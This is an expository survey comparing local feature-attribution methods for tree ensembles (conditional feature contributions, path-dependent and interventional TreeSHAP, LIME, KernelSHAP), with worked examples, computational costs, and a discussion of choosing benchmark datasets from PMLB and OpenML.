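# Comparing local explanation methods for tree ensembles across many public classification datasets

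## Tree ensembles and the two kinds of feature importance

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no conditions. The two common types are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both work on tabular data, which has a row for each case (a patient, a loan application) and a column for each feature (age, income, blood pressure). In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) still call tree ensembles the "go-to" for tabular data, ahead of deep learning, because they predict well and take little computation. Hospitals and courts use them, and the people affected have reason to want to know which features drove a prediction. Several methods address this by giving each feature a number. These numbers can differ between methods, so researchers have begun to compare the methods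 on large collections of public datasets to see how often that happens.

### Decision trees

A decision tree groups cases at points called nodes, starting with the root, which holds all the cases. A split divides the cases at a node into two groups by comparing one feature with a threshold. A node that is not split further is a leaf, which supplies the prediction. *Decision Trees*, a chapter of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. The first split sends flowers with petals no wider than 0.80 cm to a leaf for the first species. A second split, at a width of 1.75 cm, separates most of the remaining flowers into the other two species.

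At each node, the training algorithm tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over all classes, where p is a class's share of the samples at the node. At the root of the iris tree, each species makes up a third of the flowers, so the impurity is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.67. The split at 0.80 cm puts all 50 flowers of the first species on one side, where the impurity is zero, and an even mixture of the other two species on the other side, where it is 0.5. The average of the two sides, weighted by their number of flowers, is 0.33, half the impurity at the root.

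Each node also has an expected output, which is the average outcome among the training cases that reached it. For a classification tree, this is the share of each class. Prediction needs only the value at the leaf, but the values at earlier nodes are useful for explanation. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) reprints an example by Ando Saabas, a software developer, in which a tree predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. The average over all training cases, at the root, is 22.60. For one case, a split on the number of rooms lowers the expected price by 2.64, a split on the share of poorer residents by 5.04, and a split on air pollution by 1.96. The case ends in a leaf with a predicted price of 12.95.

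### From one tree to hundreds

Single trees are unstable because a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, exploited this instability by growing many randomized trees. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training set that leaves out about a third of the cases. At each node the algorithm searches only a few randomly chosen features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel when the forest combines them. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, the individual trees in Breiman's forest misclassified 19.8% of cases on average and the whole forest 3.5%. Breiman let the trees vote for a class, whereas scikit-learn averages their class probabilities, according to its *Ensembles* documentation. The cases left out of a tree's bootstrap sample, called its out-of-bag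 cases, can serve as a test set for that tree.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and adding its output to a running total. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes this process for the boosting library that appears most often in the comparisons below, which adds one tree per training step. Boosted trees are usually shallow, unlike the deep trees typical of a random forest. For a two-class problem, a further function converts the total into a probability. Explanation methods typically divide the unbounded total among the features of a boosted model, but divide a probability when explaining a forest.

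Nobody can read either kind of model directly. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation, and listing the conditions a case met in each tree helps little when there are several hundred trees.

### Importance for the whole model

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, distinguishes a feature's importance for one decision (local) from its importance for the model's decisions overall (global). Global importance is the older and simpler idea, and it assigns each feature a single number for the entire model.

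Most random forest software reports mean decrease in impurity (MDI) by default. A feature's MDI is the total impurity reduction from all splits on that feature, with each reduction weighted by the number of training cases at the node, averaged over the trees. In the iris example, both splits use petal width, so petal width receives all of the importance and the other three measurements receive none, even though a split on petal length would have isolated the first species just as cleanly. MDI takes little extra computation because training already computes the impurity reductions, but it has two well-known flaws. It uses only training data, so splits that merely fit noise still add to a feature's importance. It also favours features with many distinct values, because more possible thresholds mean more chances of a split that looks good by luck.

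Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in the same 2001 paper, measures how much a fitted model's accuracy on some data falls when the values of one feature are shuffled among the cases. Repeating the shuffle gives a steadier estimate. Breiman tried this on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, with a forest that predicted each member's party from 16 votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

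Permutation importance avoids both of MDI's flaws because it can be computed on held-out data. But when two features are strongly correlated, shuffling one leaves the model with access to the other, so both can look unimportant. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* includes a breast cancer example in which no feature appears to matter. Overlapping information can also make a redundant feature look important. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second in importance, behind variable 2 and ahead of variable 6. Yet adding variable 8 to a forest that already had variable 2 cut the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead cut it to 26.4%. Variable 8 mostly repeated the information in variable 2. Permutation importance measures how much a particular model relies on a feature, which can differ from the feature's predictive value.

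### Explaining a single prediction

A global ranking is of little use to a rejected loan applicant. A local explanation gives each feature an attribution, a signed number showing how far the feature moved the output for that one case and in which direction. The methods that matter most here are additive, meaning that the attributions for a case sum to its prediction minus the model's average output. In the house-price example, the three attributions are −2.64, −5.04 and −1.96, which together account, up to rounding, for the drop from 22.60 to 12.95. MDI can't show whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction, because an impurity reduction has no direction.

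Breaking a prediction down in this way gives conditional feature contributions (CFCs). The method follows a case down each tree, credits each change in expected output to the feature used at that split, and combines the results across the trees. Many people call CFCs Saabas values, after the developer of the software, though earlier work, such as *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013), took a similar approach.

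SHAP values come from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. The method reveals a case's features one at a time, records how the expected output changes with each one, and averages those changes over every possible order. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, gave a fast exact algorithm for tree models, now usually called TreeSHAP. They also pointed out that a CFC is the same kind of calculation for a single order, the one in which the tree splits on the features.

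Local explanations can also produce a global score, usually by averaging the absolute values of a feature's attributions over all cases. Without the absolute values, a feature that raised half the predictions and lowered the other half could appear to have no effect. CFCs and SHAP values can therefore each produce a feature ranking to compare with those from MDI and permutation importance.

### Why people compare the methods

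Lundberg and colleagues objected that CFCs give more credit to splits near the leaves than to those near the root, even when a model gives a positive answer only if several conditions all hold and each condition therefore deserves equal credit. A feature's CFC can also fall when the model is changed to depend more heavily on that feature. SHAP values do not have these problems. They also noted, however, that CFCs converge to SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees with yes-or-no features. Real ensembles are finite and far from random, so the two measures differ, but the theory does not give the size of the difference in practice.

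The size of the gap matters partly because SHAP values take longer to compute than CFCs, which need only one walk down each tree. SHAP values were once impractical for large datasets. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for one kidney disease dataset. TreeSHAP is much faster, but its running time still grows with the square of the trees' depth, and random forests tend to have deep trees. If CFCs give users nearly the same information, many users could skip the extra computation. In *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value*, Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues (2022) made a similar case for the Banzhaf value, a close relative of the Shapley value that is faster to compute. They found that the two gave essentially the same average importance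 scores on the datasets they studied.

The other reason is that different methods may explain the same decision differently. If one method ranks income first for a refused loan and another ranks postcode first, the applicant, the bank and the regulator could come away with quite different accounts of the refusal. Anyone who publishes an explanation ought to know whether different software would have changed it.

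The basic check is the correlation between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they rise together in an exact straight-line relation, −1 when one falls as the other rises in such a relation, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, used it to compare CFCs with SHAP values on 164 public classification datasets, for both random forests and XGBoost models. They reported very close agreement and stressed that CFCs take less computation "by orders of magnitude". Their comparison is the running example here.

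### Agreement and correctness

Two feature importance methods can agree and both be wrong. Loecher (2020) trained a random forest of 100 trees to predict who survived the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is just a number on a list and has no bearing on survival, but CFCs, SHAP values and MDI all gave it sizeable importance. Permutation importance, computed on out-of-bag cases, did not. When Loecher shuffled the IDs at random, the CFC result was much the same, which confirms that the importance did not come from any information in the numbers.

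The error has a common source. Every passenger has a different ID, so the training algorithm can try many thresholds and always find some that separate survivors from victims in the training data by chance. MDI, CFCs and SHAP values are all based on those splits and on averages over the same training cases. None of them uses outside information that could reveal the error, so their agreement is weak evidence. The effect also occurs beyond the Titanic data. In a simulation in Loecher's 2023 paper, none of the five features was related to the outcome, but MDI still favoured those with many distinct values, and SHAP values did the same less strongly.

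A SHAP value that gives passenger ID some weight may still describe the forest accurately, because the forest split on the ID and its outputs change with it. For the passenger with ID 42, SHAP values ranked the ID as the second largest influence on the predicted chance of survival, with ticket class a distant fourth. That ranking is useful for auditing the forest, but it would badly mislead someone trying to learn who survived the Titanic. Whether an attribution is wrong depends on whether the claim is about the model or about the world, and a correlation between two methods cannot show whether either kind of claim is true.

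SHAP values cannot serve as the ground truth either. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, observe that the Shapley values for a single model are "far from unique", because they depend on choices of theory and implementation. A method that matches one version of SHAP perfectly may therefore match another less well. Loecher and Qi acknowledged that they could not say which of the two scores was more meaningful, because real datasets come with no true importances to check against. Answering that question takes data in which the researcher already knows a feature's true importance, such as a simulation or a plainly useless column like the passenger ID.

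## Computing attributions that can be compared

Comparing CFCs with SHAP values starts with two attribution tables for the same model, each with a row for every case and a column for every feature. Two function calls produce these tables, but changing the functions' settings can alter the numbers more than switching between CFCs and SHAP values does. A small example, worked by hand, shows where the two methods differ and which settings matter.

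### The two formulas

With E(t) as the expected output at node t, the CFC formula for one tree is:

CFC of feature i = the sum of E(next node) − E(t), over the nodes t on the path that split on i

A random forest averages these sums over its trees, and a boosted model adds them up. If an instance's path through a tree never splits on a feature, that tree contributes nothing to the feature's CFC.

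SHAP values need a value function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v is the average output. With all of them known, it is the prediction. For a model with M features:

SHAP value of feature i = the sum of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)], over all sets S that leave out i

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S come first and i comes next. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of 1/2. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, and a model with 30 features has over 500 million of them for each attribution, so direct calculation only works for small examples.

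The second bracket has the same form as one step of a CFC, where S is the set of features that the path has already used.

### A tree with two features

Suppose a tree uses two yes/no features, A and B, and outputs 1 if both are yes and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.25. If the tree splits on A first, then when both features are yes, learning that A is yes raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and learning that B is yes raises it from 0.5 to 1. The conditional feature contributions (CFCs) are therefore 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B.

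SHAP also uses the other order, in which B comes first and raises the expected output by 0.25, leaving 0.5 for A. Feature A therefore gets the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375, and so does B. The table gives the attributions from both methods for all four cases, along with the CFCs from a second tree that computes the same function but splits on B first.

| Case (A, B) | Output | CFC, A first | CFC, B first | Average of the two CFCs | SHAP value |
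|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | A −0.25, B 0 | A 0, B −0.25 | A −0.125, B −0.125 | A −0.125, B −0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | A −0.25, B 0 | A −0.50, B 0.25 | A −0.375, B 0.125 | A −0.375, B 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | A 0.25, B −0.50 | A 0, B −0.25 | A 0.125, B −0.375 | A 0.125, B −0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | A 0.25, B 0.50 | A 0.50, B 0.25 | A 0.375, B 0.375 | A 0.375, B 0.375 |

In every row, each method's attributions add up to the output minus 0.25. The CFCs of either single tree differ from the SHAP values in every row, but the average over the two trees matches them exactly. The mean absolute attribution is 0.25 for both features in every column, so the differences also disappear in the global importance.

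Order matters here because the features interact. If the output were half of A plus half of B, each feature would move the expected output up or down by 0.25 whether it came first or second, and a single tree's CFCs would equal the SHAP values. The gap between CFCs and SHAP values widens as more conditions have to hold together. If the output requires five such features to be yes, and all five are, the first split moves the expected output from 1/32 to 1/16 and the last moves it from 1/2 to 1. The last feature's CFC is 16 times the first's, while all five SHAP values are 0.194.

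### Why random forests bring the two methods together

A forest corrects the single tree's bias to the extent that its trees use the features in different orders. This is why CFCs converge to SHAP values in the infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees that Lundberg and colleagues describe. A case's path through one such tree follows a random order of all the features, so each CFC from that tree is one of the terms that the SHAP formula averages. With infinitely many trees, every order occurs equally often.

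In the two-feature example, 100 trees are enough to bring a forest's CFC close to the SHAP value. If each tree picks its first feature at random, the share of trees that start with A will typically be within 5 percentage points of one half. The forest's CFC for A in the case (1,1) will then be within about 0.013 of the SHAP value of 0.375.

Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, proved a similar theorem for impurity. They define a local MDI, which follows the same path as a CFC but records the drop in impurity at each split instead of the change in expected output, and show that its average over the training cases is the ordinary MDI. With Shannon entropy (uncertainty measured in bits) as the impurity, the tree that splits on A first starts at 0.81 bits. For the case (1,1), learning that A is yes raises the uncertainty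 to 1 bit, because both outcomes are now equally likely, and learning that B is yes lowers it to 0. A's local MDI is therefore −0.19 and B's is 1. A's score is negative even though A pushed the output up, because local MDI measures the change in certainty, not the direction in which the prediction moved.

According to the theorem, local MDI importances are Shapley values for the value function v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S), the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome Y that comes from knowing the case's values for the features in S. The conditions are strict:

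- The features and the outcome are categorical, and each split creates one branch for every value of its feature.
- Impurity is Shannon entropy.
- The trees are fully grown, and each node picks its feature at random without comparing candidates.
- The number of trees and the size of the training sample are both infinite.

The paper extends its main results to other impurity measures and to regression, and notes that the conclusion also holds for CFCs, which then match the Shapley values of the model's output.

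Ordinary random forests do not meet the third condition, because each node splits on the best of several (K) candidate features. A strong feature then hides weaker ones and reaches the top of the tree disproportionately often. Sutera and colleagues show that when K is greater than 1, the scores still add up to the right total and an irrelevant feature still gets zero. But two features that carry equal information may get unequal scores, and a feature's score may not rise when the feature becomes more informative.

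The practical effect was small in their experiments, which used forests of 1,000 trees on two digit-recognition problems. One had seven yes/no features, the segments of a digital display, and the other had the 64 pixels of small handwritten digits. For every K they tried, the average correlation between the absolute attributions of any two methods for the same case stayed close to 1, though the spread between cases depended on K. CFCs and SHAP values were closer to each other than to local MDI. The forests were Extra-Trees, which also draw their thresholds at random, so they are closer to the theorem's conditions than a standard random forest is.

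Boosted trees break almost all of the conditions. Unless the user turns on random feature sampling, the algorithm searches every feature for the best split, so strong features repeatedly come first. The trees also stop early. With XGBoost's default maximum depth of six, for example, no path can include more than six features. Each tree also fits the errors left by earlier trees, so an additional tree fits a different target instead of adding another feature order for the same one. CFCs and SHAP values can still be close for a boosted model, although the theorems give no reason to expect it. The two are identical in a tree with a single split, which has only one feature order, and they can differ only slightly in shallow trees with weak interactions.

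### The inconsistency objection

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how a feature's CFC can fall when the model relies on it more, using two trees that score a patient's risk from fever and cough. In the first model, the risk is 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second model is the same except that a cough adds 10. This makes cough the more informative feature, so the second tree splits on cough first, while the first tree splits on fever first.

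For a patient with both symptoms, and with all four combinations equally common, the attributions are:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| Prediction | 80 | 90 |
| CFC | fever 20, cough 40 | fever 40, cough 25 |
| SHAP value | fever 30, cough 30 | fever 30, cough 35 |

Cough matters more in the second model, but its CFC drops from 40 to 25, below fever's, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. For a given value function, a feature's SHAP value never falls when the model relies on that feature more, a property that Lundberg and colleagues call consistency. They also showed the first tree to 34 people, without the attributions, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, and fewer people chose the CFC division than its reverse, which favoured fever. These answers are evidence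 of what people find fair in a simple tree, but they have little bearing on models with hundreds of trees.

Averaging over trees can remove the inconsistency, but only if the change to the model does not change the order of the splits too much. Suppose a fraction p of the first model's trees and a fraction q of the second's split on cough first. Cough's average CFC is then 40 − 20p in the first forest and 45 − 20q in the second, so it falls when q exceeds p by more than 0.25. If every node picks its feature at random, p and q are both one half, and the CFC rises from 30 to 35, as the SHAP value does. If every node compares both features, p is about one half because the features are tied in the first model, but q is 1 because cough always gives the better split in the second. Cough's CFC then falls from 30 to 25, however many trees there are.

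Most real forests lie between these extremes. More trees reduce the part of the gap that comes from chance, and more randomness in the splits reduces the part that comes from greedy selection. Neither removes the faults that CFCs share with SHAP values, such as giving credit to meaningless features with many distinct values.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

SHAP values are consistent only relative to a value function. TreeSHAP offers two, which differ in how they define the model's output when some features are unknown.

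The path-dependent version follows the case's own branch at a split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. It needs no extra data, because the tree already stores these shares.

The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from a background case, runs the model on the hybrid, and averages over all the cases in a background dataset. For the two-feature tree, explaining (1,1) against the single background case (0,0) gives A and B 0.5 each. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) work through essentially this example in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. Against (0,1), only A differs, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. Against (1,0), B gets 1 and A gets 0. Against (1,1) itself, both get 0. The average over the four cases is 0.375 for each feature, as before.

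The two versions agree in that example because A and B are independent. Now suppose that (0,0) and (1,1) each make up 40% of the cases and the two mixed cases 10% each, so that A and B tend to go together. The function is the same, and it treats the features alike. The attributions for the case (1,1) are:

| Method | Tree splits on A first | Tree splits on B first |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | A 0.40, B 0.20 | A 0.20, B 0.40 |
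| Path-dependent SHAP | A 0.45, B 0.15 | A 0.15, B 0.45 |
| Interventional SHAP | A 0.30, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.30 |

Path-dependent SHAP gives A three times as much credit as B in the first tree, and B three times as much as A in the second. The difference comes from how the method handles an unknown feature. If the tree splits on A first and only B is known, the method weights the two branches by the overall frequency of A, which is 50%, even though A is usually yes when B is. If only A is known, it uses the training shares below that split, which do reflect the link between A and B. CFCs use the same stored averages, so they also depend on the tree. A high correlation between CFCs and path-dependent SHAP values can therefore arise partly because both depend on arbitrary details of the same tree's structure.

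*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom et al., 2023) gives a more worrying example, in which two trees compute the same function of two features. Their first splits reduce impurity by almost exactly the same amount, so training could plausibly produce either tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP still ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees in at least 27% of cases. CFCs also differ between the trees, but interventional SHAP values are the same because they depend only on the function.

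Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values need not converge to the interventional ones as the sample grows. They call this inconsistency in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to the fever and cough objection. In simulations where two features had a correlation of only 0.3, the error of the path-dependent values stayed about the same as the sample grew, while the error of an estimator that used the background data shrank.

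One study tested XGBoost models on 96 public datasets, using the same approximation that underlies path-dependent TreeSHAP. It split each model's prediction function into main effects and interactions and estimated the importance of the largest ones. In 33 datasets, the path-dependent estimate was off by more than 30% for at least one of these components. SHAP values combine main effects with shares of the interactions, so their errors could be larger or smaller. Still, the result shows that the choice between path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP matters on ordinary data, even with trees no more than five splits deep.

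Interventional values can depend on unrealistic hybrids, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. A third value function, the conditional one, avoids this by averaging only over cases that resemble the explained case on the known features. It is hard to estimate, and it can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Path-dependent TreeSHAP began as an approximation to conditional values, but in general it matches neither conditional nor interventional values. Interventional values are easier to defend in an audit of what a model computes.

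Users can end up with different versions without noticing. Laberge and Pequignot point out that the Python library shap uses the interventional version by default whenever the user supplies reference data. The built-in functions of XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, use the path-dependent version.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Two other common methods treat the model as a black box, so they work for any kind of model. LIME creates many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They depend on how the software alters the features, how many copies it makes, how quickly the weight falls with distance, how many features the linear model may keep, and the random seed. The coefficients also need not add up to the prediction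 minus the average output, so their sizes cannot be compared directly with those of CFCs or SHAP values.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. It samples sets of features, fills in the features outside each set from background data, and chooses the regression weights so that the coefficients would equal the exact Shapley values if it used every possible set. The estimates depend on the background data, the number of sets, the seed and any penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. In tests by Lundberg and colleagues, the number of samples had to grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the random variation constant. For tree ensembles, interventional TreeSHAP computes the quantity that KernelSHAP estimates, without the sampling noise. KernelSHAP remains useful as a check on other software. A comparison that includes it or LIME should repeat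 each run with several seeds, so that random variation between runs isn't mistaken for disagreement between methods.

### Checks before a comparison

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference that the prediction is compared with, the path between the two, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. The path and the credit rule mainly concern neural networks. For trees, the value function and the reference matter most, and the distribution of altered inputs also matters for LIME. In practice, five things must match before a difference between two attribution tables can count as a difference between methods.

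The first is the output being explained, which is usually log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a class) for a boosted classifier and a probability for a forest. The conversion between them is nonlinear. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if they start at 4. A feature can therefore have the same attribution in two cases on one scale and very different attributions on the other. No simple formula converts SHAP values between the scales, although interventional TreeSHAP can explain a probability by handling the background cases one at a time.

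Both tables must also explain the same class. With two classes and probabilities as the output, the attributions for one class are exactly the negatives of those for the other, so mismatched classes flip every sign. With more classes, the error is harder to spot. Sutera and colleagues explained the class the model predicted for each case, which is sensible for one case at a time. But a column of such a table mixes explanations of different classes, so a per-feature correlation needs one fixed class throughout.

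A mismatch in the value function is the easiest to overlook. CFCs use the training shares stored in the tree, so they are best compared with path-dependent SHAP values. Comparing them with interventional SHAP values is legitimate, but it combines two differences: the use of a single feature order and the treatment of unknown features. Computing path-dependent SHAP values as well separates the two.

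The methods also need the same background data, because each explanation starts from the average output over that data. If one method starts from the training average and the other from the average over a set of test cases, their attributions have to add up to different totals. The number of background cases also matters. Liu and colleagues report that the shap library uses at most 100. In their test on 96 datasets, estimates differed from the full-data result by more than 30% in 18 datasets with 50 background cases and in nine with 100. They suggest running the analysis with 100 cases and again with 200, and enlarging the set if the results differ.

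Finally, the tables need the same columns. Software often turns a category such as marital status into several yes/no columns (one-hot encoding). For CFCs, adding up the attributions of these columns gives exactly the credit that the category would get as a single feature, since each split belongs to one column. For SHAP values it generally does not, because the formula treats the columns as separate features, so one can be known while the others are unknown. Laberge and Pequignot adapted interventional TreeSHAP to treat such columns as one feature, which the shap library did not support when they wrote.

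One test catches some of these errors. For each case, the attributions plus the method's starting value should equal the model's output. If they don't, the table probably explains a different output or class. But the test can't detect a mismatch in the value function, because different attributions can have the same sum. In the example with correlated features, 0.45 and 0.15 have the same sum as 0.30 and 0.30.

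### Running costs

The computation needed to explain one case grows as follows, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the depth and R the number of background cases.

| Method | Work for one case grows with | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | T × D | none |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, original algorithm | T × L × D² | none |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, 2026 algorithm | T × L | none |
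| Interventional TreeSHAP, original algorithm | T × L × R | background cases |

For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 20, the CFC method takes at most 20 steps and the original TreeSHAP takes about 400,000. These are rough counts that ignore how long each step takes. TreeSHAP took little time on boosted models from the beginning. Lundberg, Erion and Lee reported in 2018 that it explained a prediction from 1,000 XGBoost trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

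Newer algorithms have reduced the computation further. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) averages over orders in a different way. It uses the average effect of the feature of interest when each of the other features is known with probability p. The SHAP value is the average of that effect as p runs from 0 to 1. In the two-feature tree, the effect of A for the case (1,1) is 0.25 + 0.25p, which runs from the CFC of one tree to the CFC of the other and averages 0.375. For larger trees the effect is a polynomial in p, which the method evaluates at only eight values of p. In theory very deep trees need more, but in the paper's tests eight were enough to reach the limit of the computer's arithmetic, so the amount of computation hardly depends on depth.

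On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on CPUs. The XGBoost project has merged the CPU code for the release after version 3.2.0 and kept the same function call, so XGBoost users will get the faster method without changing their code. So will users of the shap library, which passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports results for much deeper trees, in ensembles with up to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. Its algorithm ran 15 to 30 times faster than the shap library and FastTreeSHAP, an earlier speed-up, and two to four times faster than Linear TreeSHAP, whose running time doesn't grow with the square of the depth. Some fast algorithms have been less accurate. Wettenstein and colleagues describe Linear TreeSHAP as numerically unstable, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) notes that an earlier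 algorithm by the same developers was even less stable. A study that uses a fast algorithm on deep trees should run the summation test above, which *QuadraSHAP* also uses to measure numerical error.

The interventional version has gained the most from faster algorithms, since its original algorithm repeats the work for every background case. Liu and colleagues timed the methods on a small XGBoost model of 20 trees, with 8,000 cases that also served as background data. The original interventional algorithm took 295 seconds, their own took 1.26 seconds, and path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, used three million cases, five million background cases and 127 features. Their WOODELF algorithm finished in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method on any hardware. However,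 its preparation step grows exponentially with tree depth, which makes it impractical for very deep trees.

These results weaken the case for CFCs as a fast substitute for exact SHAP values in boosted models. When exact values for a whole dataset take seconds or minutes, an approximation saves little time, and the user has to show that it is good enough. The case is stronger for large forests of deep trees, where a CFC still takes about as much computation as a prediction and the fast interventional algorithms work less well. In a benchmark of a hundred or more datasets, most of them small, the computation needed for exact SHAP values is no reason to leave out either version.

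## Choosing the datasets and fitting the models

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle in a large comparison, so the harder decisions are which datasets to include and how to fit the models. These decisions can raise or lower the agreement between CFCs and SHAP values. The comparisons discussed here take nearly all their data from two free public collections, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB) and OpenML.

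### The Penn Machine Learning Benchmark

*PMLB* (Olson, La Cava et al., 2017) contains 165 classification datasets from older sources, including the UCI repository and Kaggle. Olson et al. put every dataset in the same format, coded categories as integers and excluded datasets with missing values. Most have fewer than 5,000 cases and fewer than 500 features, though one has nearly 500,000 cases and another has 1,000 features. About half have two classes, and the rest have 3 to 26. *PMLB v1.0* (Romano, Le et al., 2020) adds regression problems and an automatic report on each dataset that flags duplicate and missing values.

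Loecher and Qi describe their 164 PMLB datasets as "not generated by simulations", but the collection mixes real data with simulated data and artificial puzzles. Several datasets come from GAMETES, a program that simulates genetic data in which gene variants affect the outcome only in combination. In another, parity5, the class depends on whether the number of yes values among five yes/no features is odd or even. Researchers know which features matter in these datasets, so a small part of PMLB could be used to test whether explanations are correct, as well as whether the methods agree.

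CFCs and SHAP values can differ widely on such puzzles. In parity5, knowing any four features leaves the expected output at 0.5, and the fifth moves it to 0 or 1. For a case with output 1, a single tree's CFCs therefore give 0.5 to the last feature on the path and nothing to the other four, while the SHAP values give 0.1 to each. A forest removes this difference if its trees end on different features. The two methods will tend to agree less on a collection of datasets with many strong interactions than on one where most features act separately.

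Many PMLB datasets are easy to predict. Olson and colleagues tuned 13 algorithms on each one and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common classes don't count more than rare ones. The best algorithm reached at least 0.9 on 87 of the 165 datasets, but no algorithm did well on three of the GAMETES datasets.

The collection also contains families of related datasets. When Olson and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well each algorithm performed on them, most of the GAMETES datasets fell into one group. Both wine quality datasets and several thyroid datasets fell into another.

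### OpenML and its curated suite

OpenML is an online platform where anyone can upload a dataset, and it now holds thousands. It computes more than 70 characteristics for each dataset, according to *OpenML* (2014), so researchers can filter by the number of cases, features, classes or missing values. Quality is harder to filter for. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of prominent studies that used OpenML datasets with unsuitable preprocessing, poor model selection or no strong baseline.

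In *OpenML Benchmarking Suites*, Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017) responded to the quality problem with CC18, a list of 72 classification datasets chosen from those on OpenML in mid-2018. Each has between 500 and 100,000 cases, fewer than 5,000 features after one-hot encoding, and at least 20 cases in every class. The smallest class must be more than 5% of the size of the largest. The list leaves out time series, datasets with no known source, multiclass problems reduced to two classes, and subsets of larger datasets. OpenML's *Benchmarking* page explains that subsets are excluded because there is no objective way to choose one.

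Another CC18 rule, which PMLB lacks, excludes any dataset that a single feature can classify perfectly or that a decision tree can solve without error in cross-validation. Algorithms all score 100% on such data, so it can't be used to compare their accuracy. The rule is just as useful for comparing explanations. If one feature decides the class, CFCs and SHAP values both give it most of the credit, and their agreement doesn't show that they would agree on harder problems.

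CC18 still has flaws as a collection of separate problems. Six of its 72 datasets, the "mfeat" ones, contain different measurements of the same 2,000 handwritten digits, and four more are also about recognising handwritten digits. The curators tried to leave out artificial data, but the list includes tic-tac-toe, in which a fixed rule determines the class of every board.

### Four selections of datasets

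The choice of data in three other comparisons was quite different from Loecher and Qi's. *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* (Doumard, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) compares LIME, SHAP and related methods on 304 small OpenML datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) uses 24 datasets to compare the SHAP values of different models that make the same prediction. Liang and colleagues tested their own local importance method on 12 datasets.

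| Study | Datasets | Cases per dataset | Features per dataset | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loecher and Qi | 164 from PMLB | mostly under 5,000 | mostly under 500 | the collection as a whole |
| Doumard and colleagues | 304 from OpenML | 51 to 9,989 | 1 to 13 | upper limits on size |
| Thackshanaramana | 24, nearly all from OpenML | 208 to 45,211 | 4 to 856 | variety of subject and size |
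| Liang and colleagues | 12 from OpenML, half of them regression | at most 2,000 in the main tests | 15 to 81 | many features |

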